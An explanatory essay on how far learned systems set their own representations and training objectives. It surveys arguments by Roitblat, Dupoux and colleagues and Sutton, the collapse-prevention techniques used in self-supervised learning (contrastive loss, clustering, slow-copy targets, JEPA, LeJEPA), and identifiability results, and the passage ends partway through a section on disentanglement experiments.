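# Whether learned systems can choose their own representations and objectives

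## What there is to choose, and who chooses it now

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers that a training procedure has worked out from data, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Neural networks are the usual kind today. A network starts out as random numbers, but after training it often responds to features nobody specified, such as edges and textures in photographs. Engineers still choose the photographs, the layout of the network, the score that training is meant to improve and the purpose of the system. Whether such a system can choose its own representations (its internal code) and objectives (the standard it learns by) therefore depends a good deal on which of these parts is meant.

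### One small encoder

A small network can be described in full. Its input is a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 numbers because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The first layer computes 256 weighted sums of those numbers and replaces every negative sum with zero. The second layer computes 64 weighted sums of the 256 results. The output is a list, or vector, of 64 numbers. This vector is the photograph's representation, and a network that turns an input into its representation is called an encoder. The network's parameters are its weights, plus one constant for each sum. This network has 803,136 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

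Before training, the parameters are random and the 64 numbers are just a scrambled digest of the pixels. Training needs an objective, a quantity to lower or raise. In the traditional set-up people label each photograph "cat" or "truck", a small extra layer guesses the label from the 64 numbers, and the objective is a loss that grows as the guesses get worse. Gradient descent does the rest. For each parameter it calculates how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and then it moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

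θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of sensitivities and η for the size of the step. The computer repeats this many thousands of times, using a new handful of photographs each time.

Labels cost money, and self-supervised learning does without them. The target, meaning whatever the system has to predict for a given input, comes from the data or from the model itself. A position paper from Meta, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, has a compact notation for this. A task generator G takes a raw sample x and splits it into an input and a target:

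(x_in, x_tar) = G(x)

For the small encoder, G might blank out a square of 8 by 8 pixels. Then x_in is the photograph with a hole in it and x_tar is the missing square. Training looks for the parameters

θ* = arg min_θ E_{x∼D} L(f_θ(x_in), x_tar)

which in words are the parameters that make the loss as small as possible on average over photographs x from a collection D, with f_θ as the encoder. (Since 64 numbers are not a square of pixels, a second small network has to turn the one into the other. Engineers usually throw it away afterwards.) The hope is that nothing can fill in a dog's missing ear very well without a code that carries some information about dogs. SimCLR, MoCo, DINO and I-JEPA, all of which Dupoux and colleagues list, are well-known image learners of this general family, each with its own way of making targets.

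This uses no human labels, but a person wrote G. Another engineer could have turned the photograph grey and made the lost colours the target, and a different set of features might then have lowered the loss.

### Four levels of choice

There is no standard list of the things a learner might choose. One way to sort them is by how much each choice takes for granted, which gives four levels:

1. Values within a fixed format. The encoder always puts out 64 numbers, but training settles whether the ninth one goes up for fur, for straight edges or for something that has no name.
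2. The format itself, for example 64 numbers instead of 640, or a list of objects and their positions instead of a vector.
3. The criterion of success. Someone decided that filling in the missing square is what counts, and that naming the animal is not.
4. The problem to work on. Why learn from snapshots at all, and not from sound recordings?

The division between what the engineer chooses and what training determines is not quite strict. The encoder cannot add a 65th number to its format, but if training drives 40 of the 64 to zero for every photograph, the format in effect has only 24.

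Here, a system "chooses" something when several alternatives were open and the system's own processing, not a designer's decision, selected one of them. This doesn't require a mind that deliberates. A chess program chooses a move in this sense whether or not it experiences anything.

The first condition rules out fitting a straight line to a hundred scattered points by least squares, because the formula admits exactly one best line. Whoever picked the formula and the points has already fixed the answer, and the machine only computes it. The small encoder has more room, because a great many settings of its 803,136 parameters will fill in the squares about equally well, and no engineer picks among them. The result still depends on inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to some solutions over others that fit its data equally well. Choosing in this sense is a matter of degree, because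 part of that bias comes from the architecture, which people designed, and part of the outcome comes from the random starting numbers, which can hardly be called anyone's choice.

### Seventeen entries against one

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat (2025) lists what people and the machine each contribute to a generative model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The human list has seventeen entries. People supply the training data. They choose the number and types of layers in the network, how the layers connect and what function each unit applies. They set the number of attention heads (the parts of a language model that relate each word to the others) and the amount of text the model can take in at once. They choose the tokens, which are the fragments that text comes in, and the vectors that represent them.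 They also choose the training task, the regimen for each layer, the optimization method and the measures of progress. For reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, they provide the feedback and the rules by which it changes the parameters. They write the prompt, set the temperature (how random the output is) and select the problems. The only machine contribution listed is adjusting the parameters by gradient descent.

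That leaves the machine with the first of the four levels. Roitblat calls the part humans supply "anthropogenic debt". He argues that a model would have to clear this debt by creating its own representations and evaluations before it could count as autonomous or generally intelligent. He compares crediting today's models with solving problems to crediting a runner who drove nearly the whole marathon and then walked over the line. He also argues that some problems can be solved only by an insight that restructures them, and that no known method produces such insights.

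He leans on a formula that the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos published in 2012:

learning = representation + evaluation + optimization

Evaluation is the objective, and optimization is the search for parameters that do well on it. According to Roitblat, people provide the representation and the evaluation, and the machine does the optimization, using a method that people also choose.

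Roitblat's most persuasive case is a set of visual puzzles called Bongard problems. Each shows two groups of six line drawings, and the solver has to state what the drawings in the first group share and those in the second lack. The answer can be any visual relation. In 2018 a developer named Kharagorgiev had some success with a neural network on a simplified version. The network saw five drawings from each group and, instead of stating the difference, had to pick which of two further drawings belonged with the first group. He had also pretrained it on a million images built from 24 kinds of basic shape. Roitblat concludes that most of the intelligence was Kharagorgiev's. That seems right on the second and third levels, because a person replaced an open question with a closed one, and training then found parameter values that fitted it.

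Roitblat's argument is weaker where he discusses a clinical trial that compared a language model working alone with physicians, some of whom could use the model. The investigators had spent considerable time refining the prompt for the model-alone condition, and he attributes the difference between the groups to the person who wrote it. That may well explain why the model did better alone than when physicians with no practice at prompting used it. It does not explain where the diagnoses came from, because the prompt was "zero-shot", meaning it contained no solved examples.

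The score of seventeen to one has a similar problem, because it counts headings regardless of how much each one settles. The small encoder's design fits in a paragraph, but training sets 803,136 values, far too many to list in one. People also supply the data, though, and a language model's data are a large part of everything people have written. One entry, the representation of words "as tokens and vectors", combines two levels of choice. People fix the list of tokens and the length of each vector, but in an ordinary language model the numbers inside the vectors are parameters, so gradient descent sets them. Putting those numbers on the human list assumes that they aren't a representation the system made for itself, which is the question at issue.

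Roitblat rightly insists that a correct answer does not reveal the method behind it. A system could pass a test by memorizing answers as easily as by reasoning. The same caution applies to the training rule. Gradient descent can be written in one line, but only examining the code it produces can show whether that code is simple or intricate, and whose ideas are in it.

### Learning as an outsourced job

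Dupoux and colleagues similarly write that learning in current AI is "outsourced" to human experts. They describe an assembly line in which engineers collect and curate several kinds of data, use each kind to train a different component, and design a loss or reward for each. A large language model is first trained to predict the next token on a huge body of text, then trained separately by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Experts found that sequence by trial and error, and the model doesn't control when one phase stops and the other begins. After release it learns essentially nothing. If the world changes and no longer matches the training data, people have to gather new data and adapt the model or build another. A toddler with a new toy, by contrast, may fiddle with it, watch another child use it, or daydream about it, and switches between these activities unaided.

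In the equations for the small encoder, training finds θ but requires D and G to be chosen beforehand. Dupoux and colleagues say that both typically require considerable human expertise and need careful tailoring to each domain. The set-up also has no way to decide which photographs would be worth adding next.

Yet they think much better of what happens inside the encoder than Roitblat does. They credit this type of learning with discovering abstract representations, which can run in layers from simple sensory features up to concepts. Their example is CURL, which learns a compact code from raw pixels and passes it to a second system that learns to act. They report that this did as well as an agent working from hand-coded states of the world. Their objection is therefore at a higher level than Roitblat's. The encoder may find its own features, but it doesn't control its data, its targets or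 the timing of its training. They would give that control to a meta-controller, which so far exists only as a blueprint.

The diagnosis is hard to dispute as a description of how laboratories work, but the comparison with children is less clear-cut as a standard of autonomy. Dupoux and colleagues themselves stress that no animal starts from a random network. Evolution supplies a nervous system whose structure guides what the animal can learn and how fast. If a child's learning is still its own despite that inheritance, then getting some settings from outside cannot by itself disqualify a system from being autonomous, and the argument has to be about which settings come from outside and how many.

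### The case that learned features won

Complaints about ready-made representations are older than deep learning. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected that much of traditional AI began from representations that programmers had coded by hand, and so skipped perception, the process of making sense of raw data. They criticised two programs in passages excerpted in Harkness's *Salient Sentence Summary*. BACON modelled scientific discovery and could recover laws such as Kepler's from tables of measurements, but it was given a neat, hand-picked selection of data, while Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to read them. The Structure-Mapping Engine found analogies by matching the parts of one description to the parts of another. Writing those descriptions involved many somewhat arbitrary decisions. The program's performance was highly sensitive to these decisions, and in every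 published example they happened to suit the analogy.

Chalmers and colleagues rejected in principle the obvious defence that a separate "representation module" would one day supply the descriptions and that research on analogy could go ahead in the meantime. They held that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought, because what a person sees in a situation depends on what the person is trying to do with it. Defenders of structure-mapping still held that splitting analogy into stages is useful. The objection still has some force against the small encoder, which is a representation module of this sort, because it produces the same 64 numbers for a photograph whatever question comes next.

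But nobody wrote those 64 numbers by hand, and the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that progress usually comes this way. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, he notes, statistical methods that used much more computation outperformed programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Early computer vision searched for edges, "generalized cylinders" or SIFT features, which are hand-designed summaries of the brightness changes in a small patch of an image. Deep networks have replaced all of these and perform much better. Sutton concludes that building in human knowledge helps for a while, then plateaus and even gets in the way, and that methods that scale with computation, namely search and learning, overtake it. He thinks the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so designers should build in only the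 "meta-methods" that can find them.

Sutton's essay is a brief history based on cases he selected, and he leaves out cases that went the other way. It is also about performance. Learned features beat hand-made ones, which is good evidence that people were poor at specifying features, but that is not quite the same as evidence that a system chose them. Sutton also grants that modern vision networks keep some built-in notions, namely convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image, and certain invariances. People had therefore stopped writing the values but were still writing part of the format.

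The two sides can largely agree on the facts about computer chess. Sutton sees the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 as a victory of massive search over researchers' attempts to build in an understanding of the game, though he notes that learning played no great part in it. Roitblat argues that expert play by machine was practically impossible until some human, perhaps de Groot in the 1940s or Shannon in 1950, thought of representing chess as a tree of moves. Both can be right, because people no longer had to supply an understanding of the game but still had to supply the representation.

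Roitblat and Sutton disagree about how much the first level is worth. In Roitblat's view, people have already done most of the work, and the features that training finds are only the last small part. Sutton sees those features as the hard part, the endless detail that no designer could have written. Neither of them measures how tightly the human-made parts determine the features, which would settle the disagreement. If encoders with quite different architectures and quite different versions of G arrived at much the same code, the engineer's decisions would matter less than a list of seventeen suggests. If a small change to G produced a different code, the engineer would have chosen the features indirectly, without knowing which ones.

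## How self-supervised systems set their own training targets

Self-supervised systems learn without human labels, but the extent to which they set their own targets depends on the method. The target may be a piece of raw data that engineers have hidden, the number of a cluster into which the system has sorted the input, or the output of an older copy of the same network. People still write the task generator G, and when the network supplies more of the target, designers have had to add more safeguards against useless targets.

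### Targets cut out of the data

Language models have the simplest kind of target. The input is a stretch of text, and the target is the next token, copied directly from the text. In masked prediction, engineers blank out tokens in the middle of the text and use the originals as targets. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, was trained this way. In Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra give the example of a sentence in which one blank chases another across the savanna. A lion and an antelope could fill the blanks, while a cat and a mouse would suit a sentence set in a kitchen. To fill such blanks well, a model must represent what the words mean and what role they play in the sentence.

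A system trained to predict hidden words in text has no influence over its targets. Whoever wrote the sentence chose the word, the designers of the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) chose the units, and the engineers chose how much to hide. This limits the system's autonomy, but it also prevents the system from reaching a low loss with an encoder that ignores its input, because such an encoder would lead to the same guesses for every blank.

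Missing parts of a picture are harder to predict than missing words. A model can give every word in its vocabulary a score, and so divide its prediction between "lion" and "cheetah", but as the Meta AI essay points out, nobody can list all the patches that might fill a hole in a photograph. For the small encoder described earlier, the missing square is 192 numbers. If several fillings are plausible and the loss is the squared error, the best single answer is their average, which is a blur. Pixel targets also penalise the model for getting unpredictable details wrong, such as the precise position of each blade of grass in a field, an example from *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025).

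### Letting the encoder supply the target

One way out is to compare codes instead of pixels. The target becomes the encoder's own 64 numbers for the hidden part, and a small predictor network p has to guess them from the code for the visible part:

L = ‖p(f(x_in)) − f(x_tar)‖²

LeCun proposed this design in 2022 under the name joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA ("embedding" is another word for the representation vector). The encoder can leave the grass out of the target, so the system no longer has to predict it. In this design, the system does help determine what it must predict.

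The loss can reach zero without the encoder learning anything useful. If the encoder outputs the same 64 numbers, c, for every photograph and the predictor passes c along unchanged, the prediction always equals the target. This failure is called collapse, and gradient descent can drift into it. If every code shrinks to a tenth of its size and the predictor adjusts to match, the squared error falls to a hundredth of its previous value, though the codes are no better. At zero error, as *Social-JEPA* (2026) notes, any invertible linear transformation of the codes does equally well, so the loss doesn't fix their scale. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) also describes a partial version, dimensional collapse, in which the codes still vary from photograph to photograph but only along a few of the available directions.

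An encoder that leaves out the grass differs only in degree from one that leaves out everything. The prediction error doesn't limit how much the encoder leaves out, so something else must set that limit.

*VJEPA* (2026) proves that the encoder cannot be constant at the global minimum of its objective, which seems to contradict this. But the theorem assumes that the target network already gives different outputs for at least two inputs. The target network's parameters also come from training, so the theorem rules out a collapsed encoder only by assuming that the target network has not collapsed.

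### Contrast

The oldest of the modern remedies is to make the system tell inputs apart. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced its standard loss, InfoNCE, in 2018, and SimCLR made it popular for photographs in 2020. The generator takes a photograph and makes two "views" of it, by cropping it in two places and altering the colours, say. The encoder turns both views into codes, z and z⁺. It also encodes other photographs from the same batch, the so-called negatives. The loss is

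L = −log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(z, zⱼ)/τ) ]

where s measures how similar two codes are, τ is a "temperature" that engineers set, and the sum runs over all candidates, including the true partner z⁺. The fraction is the probability that the system assigns to the right candidate.

Suppose there are four candidates, the partner and three negatives. A constant encoder gives all four the same similarity, so the fraction is 1/4 and the loss is log 4, about 1.39, at any temperature. An encoder that gives the partner a similarity of 0.9 and each negative 0.1 has a loss of about 0.001 when τ is 0.1. Contrast therefore rules out the constant encoder, which was a perfect solution under plain prediction. With 4,096 candidates, the constant encoder's loss rises to log 4,096, about 8.3.

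The two views come from the data, but the designer decides that they are "the same" and that every other photograph is "different". This is somewhat odd, because two photographs of the same breed of dog count as different, and the loss pushes their codes apart just as it does for a dog and a truck. There are proofs of what such a loss recovers, given assumptions about how the data arose. The main complaint in the Meta AI essay is that images can differ in so many ways that finding negatives (the "different" examples) to cover them all is close to impossible.

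### Clusters as labels

In DeepCluster, which Caron and colleagues at Facebook published in 2018, the system generates its own categories. The current network encodes the whole collection of photographs, and a standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the codes into a fixed number of clusters. Each photograph's cluster number becomes its "pseudo-label", which the network trains to predict from the pixels. After each pass through the data, the program clusters the photographs again using the improved codes.

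So the network produces the labels, but people choose the number of clusters. Collapse is possible here as well, because the network can trivially predict the label if every photograph is in one cluster. To prevent this, DeepCluster refills empty clusters and samples training photographs evenly across clusters. These steps in effect build in the convenient assumption that photographs fall into many groups of similar importance, which the system did not learn from the photographs themselves.

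HuBERT, a 2021 speech model by Hsu and colleagues, is trained to predict the cluster number of each masked, or blanked-out, moment in a recording. An untrained network has no internal activations worth clustering, so the first round clusters a hand-designed summary of the sound spectrum that engineers had used for decades. The second round clusters the internal activations of the first-round model, so the system is then making its own targets, though from a starting point that people built.

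### A slow copy of the same network

BYOL, from Grill and colleagues at DeepMind in 2020, gave up negatives and clusters altogether. It keeps two copies of the encoder. The first receives one view of a photograph, and a predictor tries to guess from its code what the second copy puts out for the other view. Only the first copy learns by gradient descent. The second follows it slowly, by a rule such as

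ξ ← 0.996 ξ + 0.004 θ

in which θ stands for the parameters of the learning copy and ξ for those of the copy that supplies the target. When gradient descent works out which parameters to move, it treats the target as a fixed number. Engineers call this a stop-gradient. It means that a training step can lower the loss by moving the prediction towards the target, but never by dragging the target towards the prediction.

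The constant encoder is still a perfect solution, since both copies could always output c. In practice, training usually doesn't reach this solution, and for some time nobody could fully explain why. But the predictor and the slow copy clearly help prevent it. Balestriero and LeCun report that removing them from image methods of this kind leaves encoders that perform at chance level.

*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on whether a slight variation in the codes grows or dies away when training is close to the collapsed state. Each independent pattern of variation, i, has a driving force γᵢ and a decay σᵢ, and the ratio μᵢ = γᵢ/σᵢ determines whether it grows. The code tends to end up using more dimensions when more patterns grow. The speed of the slow copy, the share of the input that is hidden and the scaling of the predictor all shift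 this ratio. The predicted boundary between collapse and learning held up in more than 800 configurations, although these were models of tabular data, and the theory covers only early training. If the theory carries over to images, the system avoids collapse because people have chosen suitable values for these three settings.

DINO, from Caron and colleagues in 2021, also has a slow copy, but its output is a set of scores for tens of thousands of unnamed categories. Before the copy's scores become a target, the program centers them by subtracting each category's running average, which prevents one category from getting the highest score for every photograph. Centering alone would push training towards equal scores for all categories, so the program also sharpens the scores, exaggerating the differences between them. Through these two steps, the designers require the network to assign each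 photograph to a category and to spread the photographs across categories.

I-JEPA (2023) and its successors for video, V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, use the slow copy's codes for hidden parts of the input as targets, instead of its codes for altered views. In V-JEPA 2, the learning copy encodes a clip with patches missing, the slow copy encodes the full clip, and the predictor guesses the slow copy's codes for the missing patches. Assran and colleagues state that the stop-gradient and the slow averaging are there to prevent collapse.

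### Writing the preference into the loss

Other designers specify directly what a healthy set of codes looks like. VICReg (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) adds two terms to the matching of views. For the small encoder, the first term adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − standard deviation) for each of the 64 numbers, with the standard deviation measured across the batch. A constant encoder receives the full penalty on all 64. An encoder that copied one varying number into all 64 places would avoid this penalty, so the second term penalises numbers that rise and fall together.

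LeJEPA goes further and prescribes the whole distribution. Balestriero and LeCun require the codes to form an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with a bell curve along every direction. Checking that directly in 64 dimensions would be expensive. Their regularizer, SIGReg, picks random directions, projects the batch of codes onto each of them and measures how far each set of projections is from a bell curve:

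EP = N ∫ |φ̂(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

N is the number of codes, φ̂ is the characteristic function of the projections (the average of exp(itx) over them), exp(−t²/2) is the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian, and w is a weighting. With the weighting in the published code, 256 all-zero codes score about 105, while 256 draws from a Gaussian score about 1. If the projections matched a standard Gaussian exactly in every direction, the distribution of the codes would have to be Gaussian.

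Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for a fixed total amount of variation, this shape minimises the worst-case error of simple readouts when the later task is unknown. That is a principled reason to choose it, but it still rests on a preference about the future, namely that no direction in the code should get more of the variation than any other.

LeJEPA's training method is much simpler. It needs no predictor, slow copy or stop-gradient, only a weight λ that balances the Gaussian term against matching the views. A large LeJEPA encoder reached 79% on ImageNet, the standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, with only a linear classifier trained on top. About 50 architectures all reached between 91.5% and 95% on a ten-class version. But people still designed the views by hand, and their choices affected accuracy. With four views per photograph, accuracy on the full ImageNet was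 72.3% when two were large "global" crops and 53.1% when only one was.

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, argue that SIGReg does not make codes isotropic as intended, and that this is partly a good thing. They built batches of 256 codes that lay in only 48 of 64 dimensions and adjusted them by gradient descent to pass SIGReg's test. All of them passed, and 90% still passed when the codes lay in only 32 dimensions. Batches of this size are too small for the test to detect the missing dimensions reliably. In the 48-dimensional case, the spread of the codes varies across directions with a variance of about 0.010, while chance alone produces a variance of about 0.008, so the test can hardly tell the two apart. Testing more directions doesn't help, but using larger batches does. Because these batches were built to pass, they show what the test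 can miss rather than what training usually produces. But real LeJEPA codes also used far fewer effective dimensions than were available.

Das and Chaudhari also found that the two terms of the LeJEPA loss conflict. One term pushes the codes toward a round Gaussian cloud, in which a code's length is independent of its direction. The other matches the codes of different views, which favours short codes for ambiguous photographs, whose views disagree. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 78.9% with SIGReg and 80.0% with a regularizer that enforced the Gaussian shape more strictly. It rose to 81.0% when the designers dropped the requirement that length and direction be independent, which left the encoder free to use length as a kind of confidence score. Das and Chaudhari developed this into a regularizer called PolarReg, which on the full ImageNet matched LeJEPA and its variants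 in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data and ended 1.8 points higher. They also dispute how robust the original recipe is. Balestriero and LeCun recommend λ = 0.05 as a safe default, but varying λ changed accuracy on the 100-class set by up to 7.7 points.

### What the distortions throw away

Preventing collapse guarantees only that the code contains something. What it contains depends heavily on the views. If t is a distortion that the generator applies, a perfect match between views requires

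f(t(x)) = f(x)

for every photograph x, and so f cannot carry any quantity that t changes. Engineers who shift the colours at random are instructing the encoder to ignore colour.

Two crops of the same photograph tend to have similar colours, and the SimCLR team found that a network could match them on colour alone without learning much about shapes. Randomly changing the colours of each crop prevented this and made the features much better at recognising objects. But it does harm where colour matters, as Xiao and colleagues pointed out in 2021, such as in telling red cars from yellow ones or identifying many birds and flowers. In 2020, Tian and colleagues tested how the choice of views affects learning, using videos of digits that drifted over varying backgrounds. Two views might share the digit, its position or the background, and the learned representation retained what they shared. No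 set of views was best for every task. Views should share what the later task needs and as little else as possible, so choosing them this way requires knowing the task.

The equation somewhat overstates how much information is lost, because training never matches the views perfectly. Engineers also compute the training loss on the output of a small extra network, which they remove after training. In the SimCLR experiments, for instance, the layer beneath this network still held a good deal of information about rotation that the network had discarded.

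I-JEPA uses masks instead of colour jitter, but the shape of the mask matters just as much. If the hidden patches are small and scattered, a model can often fill them in from the texture of neighbouring pixels. Filling in large blocks requires some knowledge of objects. I-JEPA hides several large blocks per image, and hiding randomly scattered patches instead cut its accuracy with few labels by more than half. Balestriero and LeCun call it "relatively intuitive" to design views that share the relevant information. That may be true for photographs of dogs, because people can see what is relevant in them, but it is less obvious for a brain scan or a seismograph recording.

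Researchers have tried letting systems learn their own distortions, mostly by training a second network to alter the input so that the encoder's loss rises, while training the encoder to lower it. This has the opposite problem to collapse, because the second network can always raise the loss by erasing the input, so a person has to limit what it can change.

In 2021 Tamkin, Wu and Goodman's "viewmaker" learned to perturb its input up to a fixed limit. It roughly matched hand-tuned distortions on small photographs, and did better than the baseline distortions on speech and wearable-sensor recordings, where human intuition is weaker. Its designers still set the limit, which determined how different two inputs could be and still count as the same. ADIOS, by Shi and colleagues in 2022, learned which parts of the input to mask, with a penalty for hiding everything or nothing. Tian and colleagues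 learned colour transformations, and found that adversarial training without labels could destroy information needed for recognition. Using a few labels to protect that information gave better views. Xiao and colleagues trained several output spaces side by side, each of which preserved one kind of change that the others ignored. The designer no longer has to choose a single set of changes to ignore, but still has to list the possible kinds. In all of these cases, people set the limits within which the system learns.

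### DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2

The largest systems of this kind perform very well. DINOv3, a 2025 image encoder from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters, combines a DINO loss on whole images with a masked-patch loss that also takes its targets from a slow copy. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) froze the encoder, which had been trained without any outlines, and trained a single linear layer on its patch codes to outline the objects and surfaces in ADE20k, a collection of everyday scenes. It scored 55.9 on a 100-point measure of overlap with human-drawn outlines. Its predecessor DINOv2 scored 49.5, and SigLIP 2, which learned from captioned images, scored 42.7.

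The choices behind it fill many pages. The team started with about 17 billion public Instagram images. DINOv2 turned them into codes, and a clustering program sorted these into five levels of clusters, from 200 million at the bottom to 25,000 at the top, and sampled evenly from them. This left 1,689 million images. The team added images that resembled existing research datasets, to cover concepts relevant to later tasks, and then some of those datasets themselves. One batch in ten came from ImageNet alone. Shorter training runs show how much this mattered:

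| Training images | ImageNet, linear layer (%) | iNaturalist species (%) | Paris landmark retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering only | 85.4 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieval only | 86.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Full mixture | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

An earlier self-supervised model did the sorting, so in a sense one learned system chose the data for the next. But people set the number of clusters and the rule of sampling evenly. The review *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) describes how DINOv2's own training images were selected for their similarity to a list of curated datasets, so some human selection carried over.

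Siméoni and colleagues also ran into a problem that the objective could not fix by itself. After about 200,000 training steps, the features kept improving at classifying whole images but got worse at outlining objects, because the codes of unrelated patches grew alike. The team saw this on labelled test sets. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, takes an early version of the network, whose patches were still distinct, and penalises the current one for departing from its pattern of similarities:

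L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

The rows of X_S are the current codes of an image's patches, scaled to length 1, and X_G holds the codes from the early version of the network. The similarities between codes have to stay the same, but the codes themselves can change. In the team's comparison, this constraint raised the outlining score from 50.3 to 55.7 and left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged, at 88.0% instead of 88.2%. The target comes entirely from the network's own earlier output. However, the network could not determine that this earlier output had been better, so the engineers needed an outer criterion, a fixed measure from outside the training, and used outlines drawn by people.

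V-JEPA 2 is a similar case for video. Assran and colleagues trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. With the encoder frozen and a small classifier on top, it reached 77.3% on Something-Something v2, a test of fine hand movements. On a kitchen benchmark, the correct next action was among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. The team tuned the sampling weights of the five data sources by hand. They also filtered the largest source, a pool of YouTube videos, to favor scenes resembling the training sets of four benchmarks, including Something-Something v2 and the kitchen benchmark. They made sure that no test videos were included, and the filtering raised scores by a modest 1.4 points on average. Still, the scores partly reflect how well people matched the training data to the tests.

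The robot experiment is harder to explain by such steering. The team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video from a robot arm, without rewards or task labels, to predict how the code would change after each movement. The robot picks the movements whose predicted code is closest to the code of a photograph of the goal. In two laboratories absent from the training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, while Octo, a robot model trained to imitate demonstrations, succeeded in 15%. With a box, the figures were 65% and 10%. The samples were small, with ten attempts per task in each laboratory. People also supplied the goal photographs, including two of intermediate steps, and tried several camera positions by hand until one worked.

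A robot acting on a learned code can use only the information in that code, and the remedies for collapse don't guarantee that the code contains what the robot needs. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) argues that they mostly protect overall statistics, such as how much the codes vary and in how many dimensions. A code can keep all of those statistics and still lose the information about what an action does to the scene. This matters for newer systems such as LeWM, which trains its encoder and predictor together from pixels and uses LeJEPA's Gaussian term to prevent collapse. Some recent methods add a loss for predicting which action took place from the codes before and after it. This helps the code keep information about whatever the actions change, but someone must first define what counts as an action.

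## What unlabelled data can and cannot determine

The remedies for collapse make the small encoder's 64 numbers vary from photograph to photograph, but they don't determine what each number stands for. Whether unlimited data could determine this is a mathematical question about identifiability. A representation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data and the stated assumptions, apart from harmless changes such as renumbering the outputs or flipping their signs. If several quite different representations fit the data equally well, something else has to select one, such as an engineer, the training procedure or the random starting numbers.

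Most theorems on the subject assume that the world has hidden factors z, such as the position and size of an object, and that an unknown process g turns them into an observation, x = g(z). The learner receives only x and has to find an encoder f that undoes g.

### Position, size and their mixtures

Imagine a program that draws a single disc. One number, z₁, sets its horizontal position and another, z₂, sets its size, both relative to the average and on a suitable scale. The program draws each number independently from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now mix the two:

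u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  and  v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

A disc with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1 has u ≈ 1.41 and v = 0. In effect, the mixing turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them. The original factors have the joint density

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

which depends only on z₁² + z₂². Multiplying out the squares shows that u² + v² = z₁² + z₂², so u and v have exactly the same density. They too are independent standard normal numbers. A second program could therefore pick u and v at random, compute z₁ = (u + v)/√2 and z₂ = (u − v)/√2, and draw the disc. Its pictures would be the same as the first program's and would turn up equally often. No method that receives only the pictures can tell which program drew them, however many it gets. Other angles work as well as 45 degrees, so there are infinitely many such pairs.

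Position and size seem more natural to people than mixtures of the two, but people have more evidence than the pictures. They can push a disc along a table and see that its size stays the same.

The trick works because the Gaussian cloud of possible discs is round. If position and size were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the cloud would be a square, and turning it would produce a diamond. Then u and v would not be independent, because v would have to be near zero whenever u was near its maximum. Independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method for separating mixed signals, exploits this dependence. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that non-Gaussian factors are identifiable when they mix linearly, meaning that every measurement is a weighted sum of the factors.

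Photographs are not weighted sums of the positions and sizes of the objects in them. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; full version 1999), Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that if the mixing can take any form, there are always infinitely many solutions. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) explains that, given any two measured variables, one can always construct a function of both that is independent of the first. For example, take people's height and weight, and replace each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height, thirty percent of people fall below the 30th percentile, so the percentile is independent of height. Height and this percentile can then pass as the two basic factors. The same method works for weight and a percentile of height, so if independence is the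 only requirement, any measured variable can be treated as basic.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version aimed at neural networks. Roughly, a representation is disentangled if each of its numbers follows one factor of the world. The theorem shows that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one remixings keep the distribution of the factors the same while making every new factor depend on every old one. For factors spread evenly over a square, one such remixing stretches each into a bell curve, rotates the result and squeezes it back into the square, so the corners that helped in the linear case don't help here. Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning disentangled representations from unlabelled data requires inductive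 biases in the learner and data that suit those biases. They don't rule it out in practice, since real data may have structure that a well-chosen bias can exploit.

### Twelve thousand models

They then tested how well existing biases worked, using six variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code (here ten numbers) and rebuilds the image from it. Each variant had its own extra term to encourage disentanglement. They trained each variant at six strengths of that term, with 50 random seeds, on seven image collections, for a total of 12,600 models. Because the factors behind the images were on record, they could score every code against them.

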